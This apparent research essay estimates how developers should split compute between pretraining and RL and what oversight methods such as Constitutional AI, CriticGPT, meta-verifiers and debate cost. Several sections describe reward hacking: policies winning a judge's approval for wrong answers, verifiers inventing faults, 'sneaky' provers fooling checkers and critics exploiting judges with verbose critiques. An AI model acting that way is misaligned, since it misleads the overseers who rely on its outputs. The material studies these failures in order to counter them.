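The team used a second formula, which predicts loss from model size and tokens, to score training plans without running them. They searched 13 model sizes and 260 budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, trying about 400 splits for each. The best RL share was about 20% of total compute at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model did. If fine-tuning is ignored, these shares correspond to ratios of RL to pretraining compute of 25% and 39%. The measured runs show a similar rise. For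 the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share of the best runs grew from 5% to 32% as the budget increased.

RL's best share of compute rises with the budget because pretraining loss gets closer to a floor. Each further tenfold increase in pretraining compute improves the predicted score less, while in the formula a tenfold increase in RL compute helps as much as before. With a small budget, extra pretraining helps more than extra RL, and RL on a poorly trained model achieves little. The exact percentages matter less than the trend, since many splits come within half a percentage point of the best predicted score.

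### What the law implies when RL gets more expensive

If the formula holds, a safeguard that makes RL more expensive should barely change the best share of *spending* on RL. Suppose a check raises the cost of every RL step by 50%. The same money then buys two thirds as much RL, which subtracts log₁₀ 1.5, or about 0.18, from the logarithm. The resulting loss is almost the same for every split (not exactly, because g depends on pretraining), so the best split stays about where it was. With a fixed budget, the developer would lose about 18% of the gain from a tenfold increase in RL.

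The same reasoning applies to RL's low utilisation. Shen and colleagues looked for the best split of FLOP, but developers pay for GPU-hours. If RL runs at 0.03 to 0.09 utilisation and pretraining at 0.30, the best split, at the top of its range, would still give RL roughly 28% of the GPU-hours. RL would then use only about 4% to 12% as many FLOP as pretraining, instead of 39%.

### How far the chess results extend

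The largest budget in the search, 10²¹ FLOP, is about 100,000 times smaller than those of the largest training runs of early 2025. Shen and colleagues tested how well their law extrapolates by leaving out each of the four model sizes in turn, fitting the law to the rest, and predicting the omitted size's runs. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 for the largest, the only test that required predicting results for a model larger than any used in the fit. They warn that predictions for still larger models could be at least that far off.

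The law also assumes that RL has not begun to saturate. It is a straight-line approximation to the middle of the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues used, so it fails near the top. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models were already close to their limit and gained little from more RL. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough for a ceiling to be estimated. Their ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

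If larger models also approach a ceiling, the best RL share could stop rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds such a pattern in a theoretical model, where pretraining receives the largest share of compute and the best RL share first rises with the total budget and then falls. Supervised fine-tuning also draws on this compute, and RL gets a larger share when the fine-tuning data contain more errors. The result shows that a share that rises over one range of budgets need not keep rising, but it is not a forecast for real language models.

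The best split also depends on how one measures success. When Shen and colleagues gave each model 16 attempts at a chess puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, RL brought the larger models little or no gain, and sometimes a small loss. More pretraining was often the better use of compute. A developer who cares about a model's first answer should therefore do more RL than one who can generate many answers and check them. But Cursor reported that Composer 2's best score over several attempts rose throughout RL, so the chess result may not apply to coding agents.

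The RL share may rise more in chess than it would in language. Doubling the pretraining tokens cuts the part of the loss that depends on data by about 38% in chess, compared with about 18% in the language models the paper uses as a reference. The gains from pretraining may therefore run out sooner in chess.

Shen and colleagues did run one test on text. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, and applied fine-tuning and RL to 14 versions saved along the way. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and models pretrained for longer improved faster, which supports two parts of the law. But they used only one model size, so they could not check the effect of size, and they did not use the test to estimate the best RL share for language models.

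Other evidence from text suggests that RL can improve a model well before pretraining is finished. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that, after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. Depending on the random seed, some runs that started between 4 and 10 billion tokens did not improve at all. The result does not show that stopping pretraining so early would be a good use of a fixed compute budget.

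### Getting more from a given RL budget

Before raising the RL share, a developer can try to use the existing RL compute better. Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the budget and then levels off. They explain that extra rollouts mainly make the model more reliable on easy problems, which it can already solve, and help it find rare correct answers on hard ones. The size of the problem set limits the benefit. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem, but with 500 problems, 512 rollouts led to overfitting and 256 worked better.

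Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With the total amount of training held fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using it 100 times caused overfitting. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but the advantage levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because it could take more training steps.

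Tan and colleagues describe their results with a power law, in which the error rate falls by the same proportion each time compute is multiplied by ten and so would keep falling toward zero. Khatri and colleagues' longer runs suggest that such a law can fit the part of a run where performance improves quickly but fail to predict the level at which it stops improving.

Compute used for feedback is not available for training the policy. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided a roughly fixed RL compute budget between generating rollouts, updating the policy and running the reward model. With simple rules as the reward, the best runs of a 3-billion-parameter policy used about 72% of the budget for updates. That share fell to 44% when the feedback came from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of an answer. The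 share fell because the reward model used part of the budget, and Wilhelm and Kao do not conclude that such feedback reduces the need for updates. The best run with the process reward model answered 71.4% of questions correctly on two mathematics tests, compared with 70.8% for the best run with a plain right-or-wrong reward. On 500 questions, that is a difference of three answers, too small to show whether the extra feedback helped or hurt.

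### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares the returns to RL, inference and pretraining for frontier models. Its main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot scores on the AIME mathematics competition against RL compute and inference compute. Increasing inference compute roughly a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

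The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much RL. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

To bring in pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference. A thousand is three factors of ten, so RL would need six:

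100 times the pretraining ≈ 1,000 times the inference ≈ 1,000,000 times the RL.

Up to GPT-4, each numbered GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the one before it. Ord thinks the poor return on RL compute makes sense because RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction does.

Scaling up RL adds little to total training compute while RL is a small share of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought that most leading developers were close to that point and that the ability to scale RL with little added compute would end after perhaps one or two more tenfold increases.

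Ord also argues that much of the gain credited to RL comes from longer answers. The evidence is a comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier Claude model it was probably built on. On one set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored about 6 percentage points higher when both wrote answers of the same length. Letting it write answers up to 30 times as long added another 28 points. Training is a one-time cost, but users or developers pay for the extra tokens in every answer.

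RL taught the model to make good use of long answers, so a developer deciding how to split a training budget can reasonably count the full 34-point gain as a return on RL. A developer who also pays to serve the model has to subtract the cost of the longer answers.

### The replies from Epoch AI and others

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains from RL come largely with longer answers, and that inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. But it disputes how long the added inference cost lasts. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of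 5 to 10 each year.

This is good evidence that today's expensive abilities will become cheap, though Epoch AI notes that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models. It is weak evidence about the best training split. A developer competing to have the most capable model pays the high price at launch, and much of the later fall in price comes from better chips and software, which would make any model cheaper to run.

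Epoch AI also questions Ord's estimate of the return to RL. Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts of early reasoning models, with most of the numbers removed. RL was then a small share of training compute, so OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, although at much smaller scale than o1 and o3. Better algorithms and training tasks may have steepened OpenAI's curve in the same way.

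The charts support Ord's claim that RL had a lower return than inference on competition mathematics in OpenAI's early reasoning models. The figure of 1,000,000 has much weaker support, because it is the product of uncertain estimates. One of the two studies behind the step from inference to pretraining was about board games. If RL needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten as inference, instead of twice as many, the figure would be about 32,000.

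### What a low return means for the share

The best share of compute for RL can be sizeable even when its return is low. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining adds *a* points to a model's score and each tenfold increase in RL adds *b*, whatever the starting level. The gain from one more FLOP of pretraining is then proportional to *a* divided by pretraining compute, and the gain from one more FLOP of RL is proportional to *b* divided by RL compute. These gains are equal at the best split, because otherwise moving compute from one stage to the other would raise the score. The best ratio of post-training to pretraining compute is therefore *b* / *a*, counting only RL as post-training. Ord estimates that one tenfold increase in pretraining is worth three tenfold increases in RL, which makes the ratio one third.

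| Factors of ten in RL worth one in pretraining | Best ratio | Best share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Ord's estimate) | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 1.5 (Ord's estimate with a curve twice as steep) | 67% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

Even on Ord's pessimistic estimate, RL should get a quarter of the compute, which is within Shen and colleagues' range of 20% to 28%. The agreement may be a coincidence, since one figure comes from OpenAI's charts and the other from small chess models. The calculation also assumes steady returns, although both stages eventually saturate. Still, it helps explain why RL could grow so fast from a base of 1% and why that growth should slow. A developer below the best ratio gains by increasing RL faster than pretraining until it reaches that ratio, after which the two should grow at the same rate and RL's share should stop rising.

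In this simple model, an equal split of compute between RL and pretraining makes sense only if a tenfold increase in either brings the same benefit. No experiment described here found equal benefits. Developers who already split compute equally may be using too much on RL, or RL may provide something that the comparison leaves out.

Critics of Ord's argument in online forums take the second view. RL can teach skills that ordinary text does not contain, such as working through a long task with a particular set of tools. For those skills, the rate at which pretraining could replace RL is irrelevant. One critic imagines a case where the best RL share is 5% for abilities that either stage can teach, yet 70% of compute goes to RL because developers value the abilities that only RL can teach. The same critic expects useful text for pretraining to run out at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, after which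 extra compute would have few uses besides RL.

The percentages in that example are made up, but some of the experiments support the reasoning. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but hardly helped with code or science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. If skills transfer this poorly, each new kind of task needs its own RL. In the chess experiments, RL on hard puzzles did more than reinforce what the fine-tuned model already preferred. It sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, though it also strengthened some wrong moves.

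Ord's data cannot settle this disagreement, because they come mostly from mathematics, which models also learn from text. The critics have no measurements of how much RL the additional skills require. Khatri and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained one model on mathematics and code together, and its scores on both kept rising along predictable curves. But a frontier developer may use thousands of different environments, and no published experiment shows how the required RL compute grows with the number of environments.

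## What studies of oversight methods found, and what they cost

Many tasks that developers would like to add to RL produce results that no program can check, so people or other models have to judge the rollouts. Researchers have tried several ways to make those judgments more reliable, and these differ in how their compute use grows. A developer labels a fixed set of examples only once, while a judge that reads every rollout uses more compute the longer RL runs. Debate adds roles and rounds, each of which increases the compute needed per rollout.

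Most of the studies give no compute figures, so the figures below are estimates unless the text says otherwise. As before, N is the number of parameters in the policy and T is the number of tokens in a rollout. The baseline is a GRPO step with a rule-based reward, which takes 8NT. Except where stated, the estimates assume every model is as large as the policy and every text is T tokens long.

### Feedback from written principles

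Training on human preferences usually requires tens of thousands of human judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to replace the judgments about harm with a short list of written rules. They started from a model that was helpful but would also help with harmful requests. For each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the model wrote an answer, criticised it according to one of 16 principles chosen at random, and revised it. It did this four times per prompt. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

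The fine-tuned model next wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model picked the less harmful one using a randomly chosen principle. A reward model learned from these AI choices and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers during RL. The rest of the procedure was the same as with human labels.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model significantly less harmful than models trained on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness. It also explained its objections to harmful requests and almost never gave a canned refusal. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the team asked the crowdworkers to prefer answers that were not evasive, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

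The published counts allow a rough estimate of the extra compute for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Suppose each answer, critique or revision is 200 tokens long, and the model reads 1,000 tokens of conversation, instructions and examples before writing it.

| Extra work | Amount | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers, critiques and revisions | 9 texts for each of 182,831 prompts | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
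| Fine-tuning on the revisions | 731,000 texts of 500 tokens, including the conversation | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Writing and comparing pairs of answers | 182,831 pairs at 2,500 tokens | 0.5 × 10²⁰ |
| **Total** | | **3.7 × 10²⁰** |

If the base model was pretrained on 400 billion tokens, this is 0.3% of its pretraining compute. It is much larger compared with the RL of the time. One pass over the 1.28 million RL prompts, with PPO and 500 tokens per rollout, would take about 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the extra work equals 55% of RL. But it does not grow with the length of the run. If RL ran a hundred times as long, the same work would add about 0.6%. (The reward model does read every rollout, but training on human labels needs one too.)

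Labels collected only once can become less useful as the policy changes during training. When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of its answers to harmful prompts. A developer who wanted to run RL a hundred times as long would probably have to collect new comparisons during the run, so the cost of labeling would grow with its length.

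Some of the original work was also unnecessary for large models. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful, but large models did about as well writing the revision directly, which would have required five texts per prompt instead of nine. The team kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In Constitutional AI, the principles are used only to label the training data, and the model never learns their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching reasoning models the rules directly. Training starts with a model that has seen no safety data. The developers put the relevant safety policy before each safety prompt and have the model reason about it and answer. A reward model that can also read the policy filters out poor results. The developers then remove the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model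 on the remaining answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In the RL that follows, the same reward model provides an additional reward.

The method needs no human-written answers. On a range of safety tests, o1 outperformed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It more often resisted attempts to make it break the rules, and it refused fewer harmless requests. These results do not isolate the method's effect, because o1 also differs from the other models in its ability to reason at length before answering.

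A developer pays for the fine-tuning data once, but the RL part uses extra compute on every safety rollout. Suppose there are five safety rollouts for every 100 ordinary ones, and the reward model reads each of them along with a policy text of the same length. Each safety rollout then takes 8NT of compute for generation and update and 4NT for scoring. The five add 60NT to the 800NT used by the ordinary rollouts, or 7.5%. The overhead is low because the check covers only a small part of RL. A check for cheating on programming tasks would have to cover most of a coding model's rollouts.

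More recent methods involve more work on the scoring criteria before RL begins. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), AI models turn a constitution into a rubric (a list of criteria for scoring answers). They also write the questions, candidate answers and grading examples, while people set the overall direction through the constitution. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a reward for agents that use tools on open-ended tasks. The system tests the reward against counterexamples and accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the earlier cases correctly. It then keeps the reward fixed while it is in use. The amount of preparation does not depend on the length of the RL run, but a judge still has to apply the criteria to each rollout.

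### Critics for human reviewers

OpenAI trained CriticGPT to improve the human judgments that RL depends on (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The model reads a question and the program ChatGPT wrote in response, then points out errors. Most of its training data came from contractors who inserted subtle bugs into such programs. Each contractor described the bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Knowing the bug made it easier to tell a good critique from a merely plausible one.

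OpenAI then trained the critic much as it had trained InstructGPT, except that contractors ranked critiques instead of answers. When the critic is in use, a search generates 28 samples per program and picks the one that best combines a high reward model score with a wide range of reported problems.

On programs with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. It sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these and found about as many real bugs as it did alone.

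CriticGPT's fine-tuning took less compute than ChatGPT's. A simple extrapolation suggests that matching CriticGPT without this fine-tuning would have required a base model with about 30 times as much pretraining compute. The fine-tuning therefore seems to be an efficient use of compute, at least for finding inserted bugs, which made up most of the training data.

Running the critic is also cheap compared with human time. If the critic has 200 billion active parameters, the program is 1,000 tokens long and each critique is 500 tokens, the search and its scoring take about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At 5% utilisation, that takes an H100 about four minutes and costs 13 cents at $2 an hour. Running the same search on every RL rollout would take 60NT per rollout, or 7.5 times as much compute as the step itself. The method therefore suits a process in which people label a limited number of examples, but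 becomes expensive when models judge everything.

### Critics trained with the policy

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot has the model being trained grade its own answers on tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. The model writes several answers to a prompt, then compares them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria express values that Moonshot wants the assistant to have, and others are meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing the task better. Moonshot's data team also writes criteria for particular kinds of request.

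The critic first learns to judge from preference data during fine-tuning. During RL, Moonshot keeps training it on new rollouts from tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Learning to recognise right answers on these tasks is meant to help the critic judge other answers more accurately, and to keep its judgement current as the policy changes. Moonshot credits the method with broad improvements, including in creative writing and complex reasoning. But K2 changed in many ways at once, so its benchmark scores don't show how much the critic contributed.

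The compute required depends mainly on the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair in a group of K answers takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, and each comparison uses 4NT of compute to read two answers. The overhead is therefore (K − 1)/4 of the 8NT used per rollout.

| Answers per prompt | Every pair | Each answer against one common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 38% |
| 8 | 175% | 44% |
| 16 | 375% | 47% |

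These figures cover only reading, so any written reasoning would add to them, and they apply only to prompts without a checkable answer. If such prompts account for a fifth of RL compute, comparing every pair in groups of eight adds 35% to total RL compute. Larger groups give GRPO a better estimate of the average reward, but this kind of judging then takes more compute per answer unless the developer limits the number of comparisons.

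A small critic can be enough if it is trained for the task. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter policy that wrote a new rubric for each subtask and scored its own work against it. The table gives average success on a benchmark of multi-step crafting tasks, with Kimi as the large outside model.

| Who writes the rubric | Who scores | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | policy | 71.41% |
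| policy, untrained for this | policy | 72.26% |
| Kimi | Kimi | 73.10% |
| policy, trained to write rubrics | policy | 74.84% |

The untrained policy and Kimi differed by no more than the variation between runs, but training the policy to write rubrics raised success by another 2.6 points. If the Kimi model has 32 billion active parameters, like K2, using it as the judge takes eight times as much compute per token as using the policy. For a judge that writes as much as it reads, Kimi would then add 400% to the step's compute, while the policy would add 50%. However, training the policy to write rubrics required tasks whose results someone could check, because the rubrics were compared with verified outcomes.

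By contrast, *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) found that larger judges consistently learned better rewards. It trains a judge and a generator against each other, using only examples of good answers. On some tasks, the judge had to be substantially larger than the generator to match training with verifiable rewards. Training was also unstable on a task based on grant applications. A judge trained this way has to read each rollout and then learn from it, so it uses as much compute as a value critic of the same size. A judge with as many parameters as the policy adds 8NT, which doubles the compute for the step. One with four times as many parameters adds 400%. Developers can discard the judge after training, so it doesn't add to the compute needed to run the finished model.

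### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the checked verifier

These critics may also need checking, and DeepSeek trained a separate model to check a critic of mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built that critic, which they call a verifier, because checking final answers is not enough. A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer. The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error.

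The team collected 17,503 problems that require proofs, mostly from competitions, and had an existing DeepSeek model write and repeatedly refine solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these solutions, and the team trained the verifier by RL to reproduce the scores. For a true score *s* and a predicted score *s′*, the reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*| if the output had the required format.

The verifier can earn this reward in full even when its analysis is wrong. Suppose a proof contains a minor error and deserves a score of 0.5. The verifier could miss that error, invent a different one, and still earn the full reward by giving the proof 0.5. Its analysis would then mislead anyone who used it to correct the proof.

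To close the loophole, mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and the team used these grades to train a meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became

reward = format × score accuracy × quality of the analysis,

where the meta-verifier supplies the last factor. Because the factors multiply, a correct score with an invented fault can now earn nothing. On proofs kept out of training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained equally accurate. The meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, and the verifier had trained to satisfy it, so part of the gain may reflect its particular tastes.

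Next, the team trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. At first this generator was a poor judge of its own work, and tended to call a proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So the team had it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-assessment).

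If an honest self-assessment has a quality of 1, the reward works out as follows:

| True score of the proof | Self-assigned score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator always earns a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and a still higher reward for a better proof. Its best strategy is therefore to find and fix its own mistakes before it finishes.

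As the generator improved, it produced proofs whose errors the verifier often missed on a single reading. To label these proofs, the system has the verifier analyse each one n times and makes m checks of every analysis that reports a fault. An analysis is confirmed if a majority of its checks agree with it. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, it gets 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is discarded. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment.

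### What the checked verifier cost

The model builds on DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses about 37 billion parameters per token. The table gives the estimated compute for one proof by the generator and one analysis in the verifier's own training, assuming one judgment for each and no reuse of stored results.

| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Generator writes a proof with self-assessment and trains on it | 8NT |
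| Verifier judges the proof | 4NT |
| Verifier judges the self-assessment | 4NT |
| Verifier's own training: read a proof, write an analysis, update on both | 16NT |
| Meta-verifier reads the proof and the analysis and writes a judgment | 6NT |
| **Total** | **38NT** |

If the verifier trains on as many analyses as the generator does on proofs, the scheme takes nearly five times as much compute as training the generator alone. This estimate is probably too high, because the verifier needs to read only the finished proof, not the reasoning behind it. If the finished texts are a tenth as long as the reasoning behind them, the total falls to about 24NT, or three times the generator's 8NT. The multiple may be higher in chip time, since much of the added work is generating text.

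Automatic labelling takes more compute per proof but covers far fewer proofs. If each proof gets 16 analyses, half of them report faults, and each of those is checked four times, one label takes 256NT, as much as 32 ordinary rollouts. Labelling one proof for each of the 17,503 problems would take as much compute as 560,000 ordinary rollouts of the same length, fewer than Olmo 3 used in its original RL run. At 20,000 tokens per text, that is about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.1% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. Harder proofs would require more analyses, so each new round of labels would take more compute as the generator improved.

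The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results also required a great deal of compute at the time of use. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each of them 64 times, and then refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. If every refined proof also received 64 analyses, a single hard problem could require about half a million analyses, or roughly 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP on the assumptions above. That is about half the estimate for labelling the entire set of problems.

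In a simpler test with one attempt per proof, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems like those in a Chinese national competition. DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and the generator had been trained to satisfy that verifier, so the test may favour the model. The competition results are stronger evidence because human experts graded those proofs.

Most of this compute is hard to count as overhead. Without the verifier, there would have been no reward for proofs that lack a final answer, so RL on them would not have been possible. A developer who cared only about mathematical ability would have had the same reason to build it. The check on the verifier is a clearer case of oversight, because it improved the verifier's explanations but not the accuracy of its scores. But the generator's self-assessment and the automatic labels both rely on this check, so it contributed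 to performance too.

### Debate without training

In a debate, one model proposes an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. The hope is that a weak judge can assess a stronger model's work if an equally strong opponent points out the errors. Experiments on fixed models have produced mixed results, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps. The study paired five strong models with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge assessed each proposed answer after hearing either the proposer's defence alone or both the proposer and a critic.

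The critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of the five critic-judge pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. A developer could test both conditions before running a critic in every rollout, though five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

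Where debate helped, it cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. That is useful for RL, because accepting a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat the mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable gain, so a single critique provides most of the benefit. It takes about 4NT if the critic writes as much as it reads, which is about half the compute of an 8NT step.

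The judge's ability to use a critique may be the limiting factor. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found the difference stated in its title. This is a problem for schemes that use a cheap model to judge an expensive one. The paper also examines debates with several judges. If each judge reads the debate independently, the cost of judging rises in proportion to the number of judges.

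### Training models to debate

A judge that works well on fixed models may fail when a policy trains against it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early test of training with debate. The debaters argued about the answers to reading-comprehension questions and learned from preferences between arguments. Over training, a debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became more accurate. A comparison model that argued alone also became more persuasive, and its rate of winning the judge's vote rose from 36% to 50%.

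Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried a related method in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that would fool it. They repeatedly retrained the verifier on the results. The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. If both provers produce equally many rollouts and the verifier is a tenth of their size, training takes about 17.6NT for each helpful rollout, or 120% more than an 8NT step. Most of the increase comes from the second prover.

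The largest test of debate in RL so far is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The trained model played both the generator, which solved the problem, and the critic, which had to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. If six favoured the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

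| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Program that knows the right answer | 77.3% |

The gain from the critic is small, closing about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the program. The critic mattered more after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the policy learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak. On a task where nobody knows the right answers, a developer would not know when to stop a run that used the judge alone.

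A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues had a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate raised accuracy, but the critic learned to exploit the judge. The policy in that experiment could already solve most of its problems before training, which may explain part of the difference. In the DeepMind team's early runs, the critic also exploited the judge, soon winning nearly every debate by writing at length. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words solved the problem, but it also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated error. The team thinks that without such limits, critics will probably exploit the judge by default.

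In preliminary runs, a critic that stayed fixed while the policy trained was no better than no critic. Untrained critics did succeed in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, but the models being judged there were not learning from the verdicts. If a critic must learn alongside the policy to stay useful, developers cannot avoid the cost of training it.

### What each role and round adds

Kenton and colleagues say that debate needs more training steps to reach its best accuracy, partly because only about half of each batch trains the generator. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. They don't report the compute in FLOP, and the size of the Gemini models isn't public.

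If the judge is a quarter of the policy's size, eight verdicts take 8NT, so a rollout takes 16NT even without a critic. In a debate, a rollout that trains the generator takes 20NT, because the critic has to read the solution and respond, and one that trains the critic takes about 18NT. With the batch split equally between the two kinds, each pair takes 38NT. This is 2.4 times the 16NT needed without debate, before counting the effect of the lower learning rate.

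A rebuttal by the generator adds a third turn to train. Only a third of the rollouts then train the original solution, and the same calculation gives 64NT, or four times the compute used without debate. The extra turn did not help with the normal judge, but it did when the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The weak judge with three turns led to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with two.

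The extra turn would not have saved compute in this case. Eight verdicts from a judge that barely writes take about 4NT instead of 8NT, so the three-turn debate would take 52NT, still well above the 38NT for two turns with the normal judge. More debate can make up for a weak judge, but it makes sense mainly when no better judge is available.

### Sorting the methods by how their cost grows

The estimates in the table are precise enough to distinguish patterns of growth, but not to rank methods with similar values. Debate is compared with RL that uses the same judge without a critic.

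| Method | How the cost grows | Estimated extra compute for RL | Effect on ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | mostly paid once | 55% of a short run, 0.6% of one 100 times as long | little change in helpfulness |
| CriticGPT | training paid once, then a cost per labelled example | about four chip-minutes per example | better bug reports |
| Deliberative alignment | data paid once, then a cost per safety rollout | 7.5% | fewer needless refusals |
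| Kimi K2's self-critique | per rollout, and with group size if it compares every pair | 44% to 175% on prompts without checkable answers | improvement reported, but not isolated |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | per rollout, plus training and relabelling for the verifier | 200% to 375% | large gain in writing proofs |
| Prover-verifier training | with each added prover | 120% | solutions easier to check |
| Debate with one critique | with each added role | 140% | accuracy up 2 points and more stable |
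| Debate with a rebuttal | with each added round | 300% | helps mainly with a weak judge |

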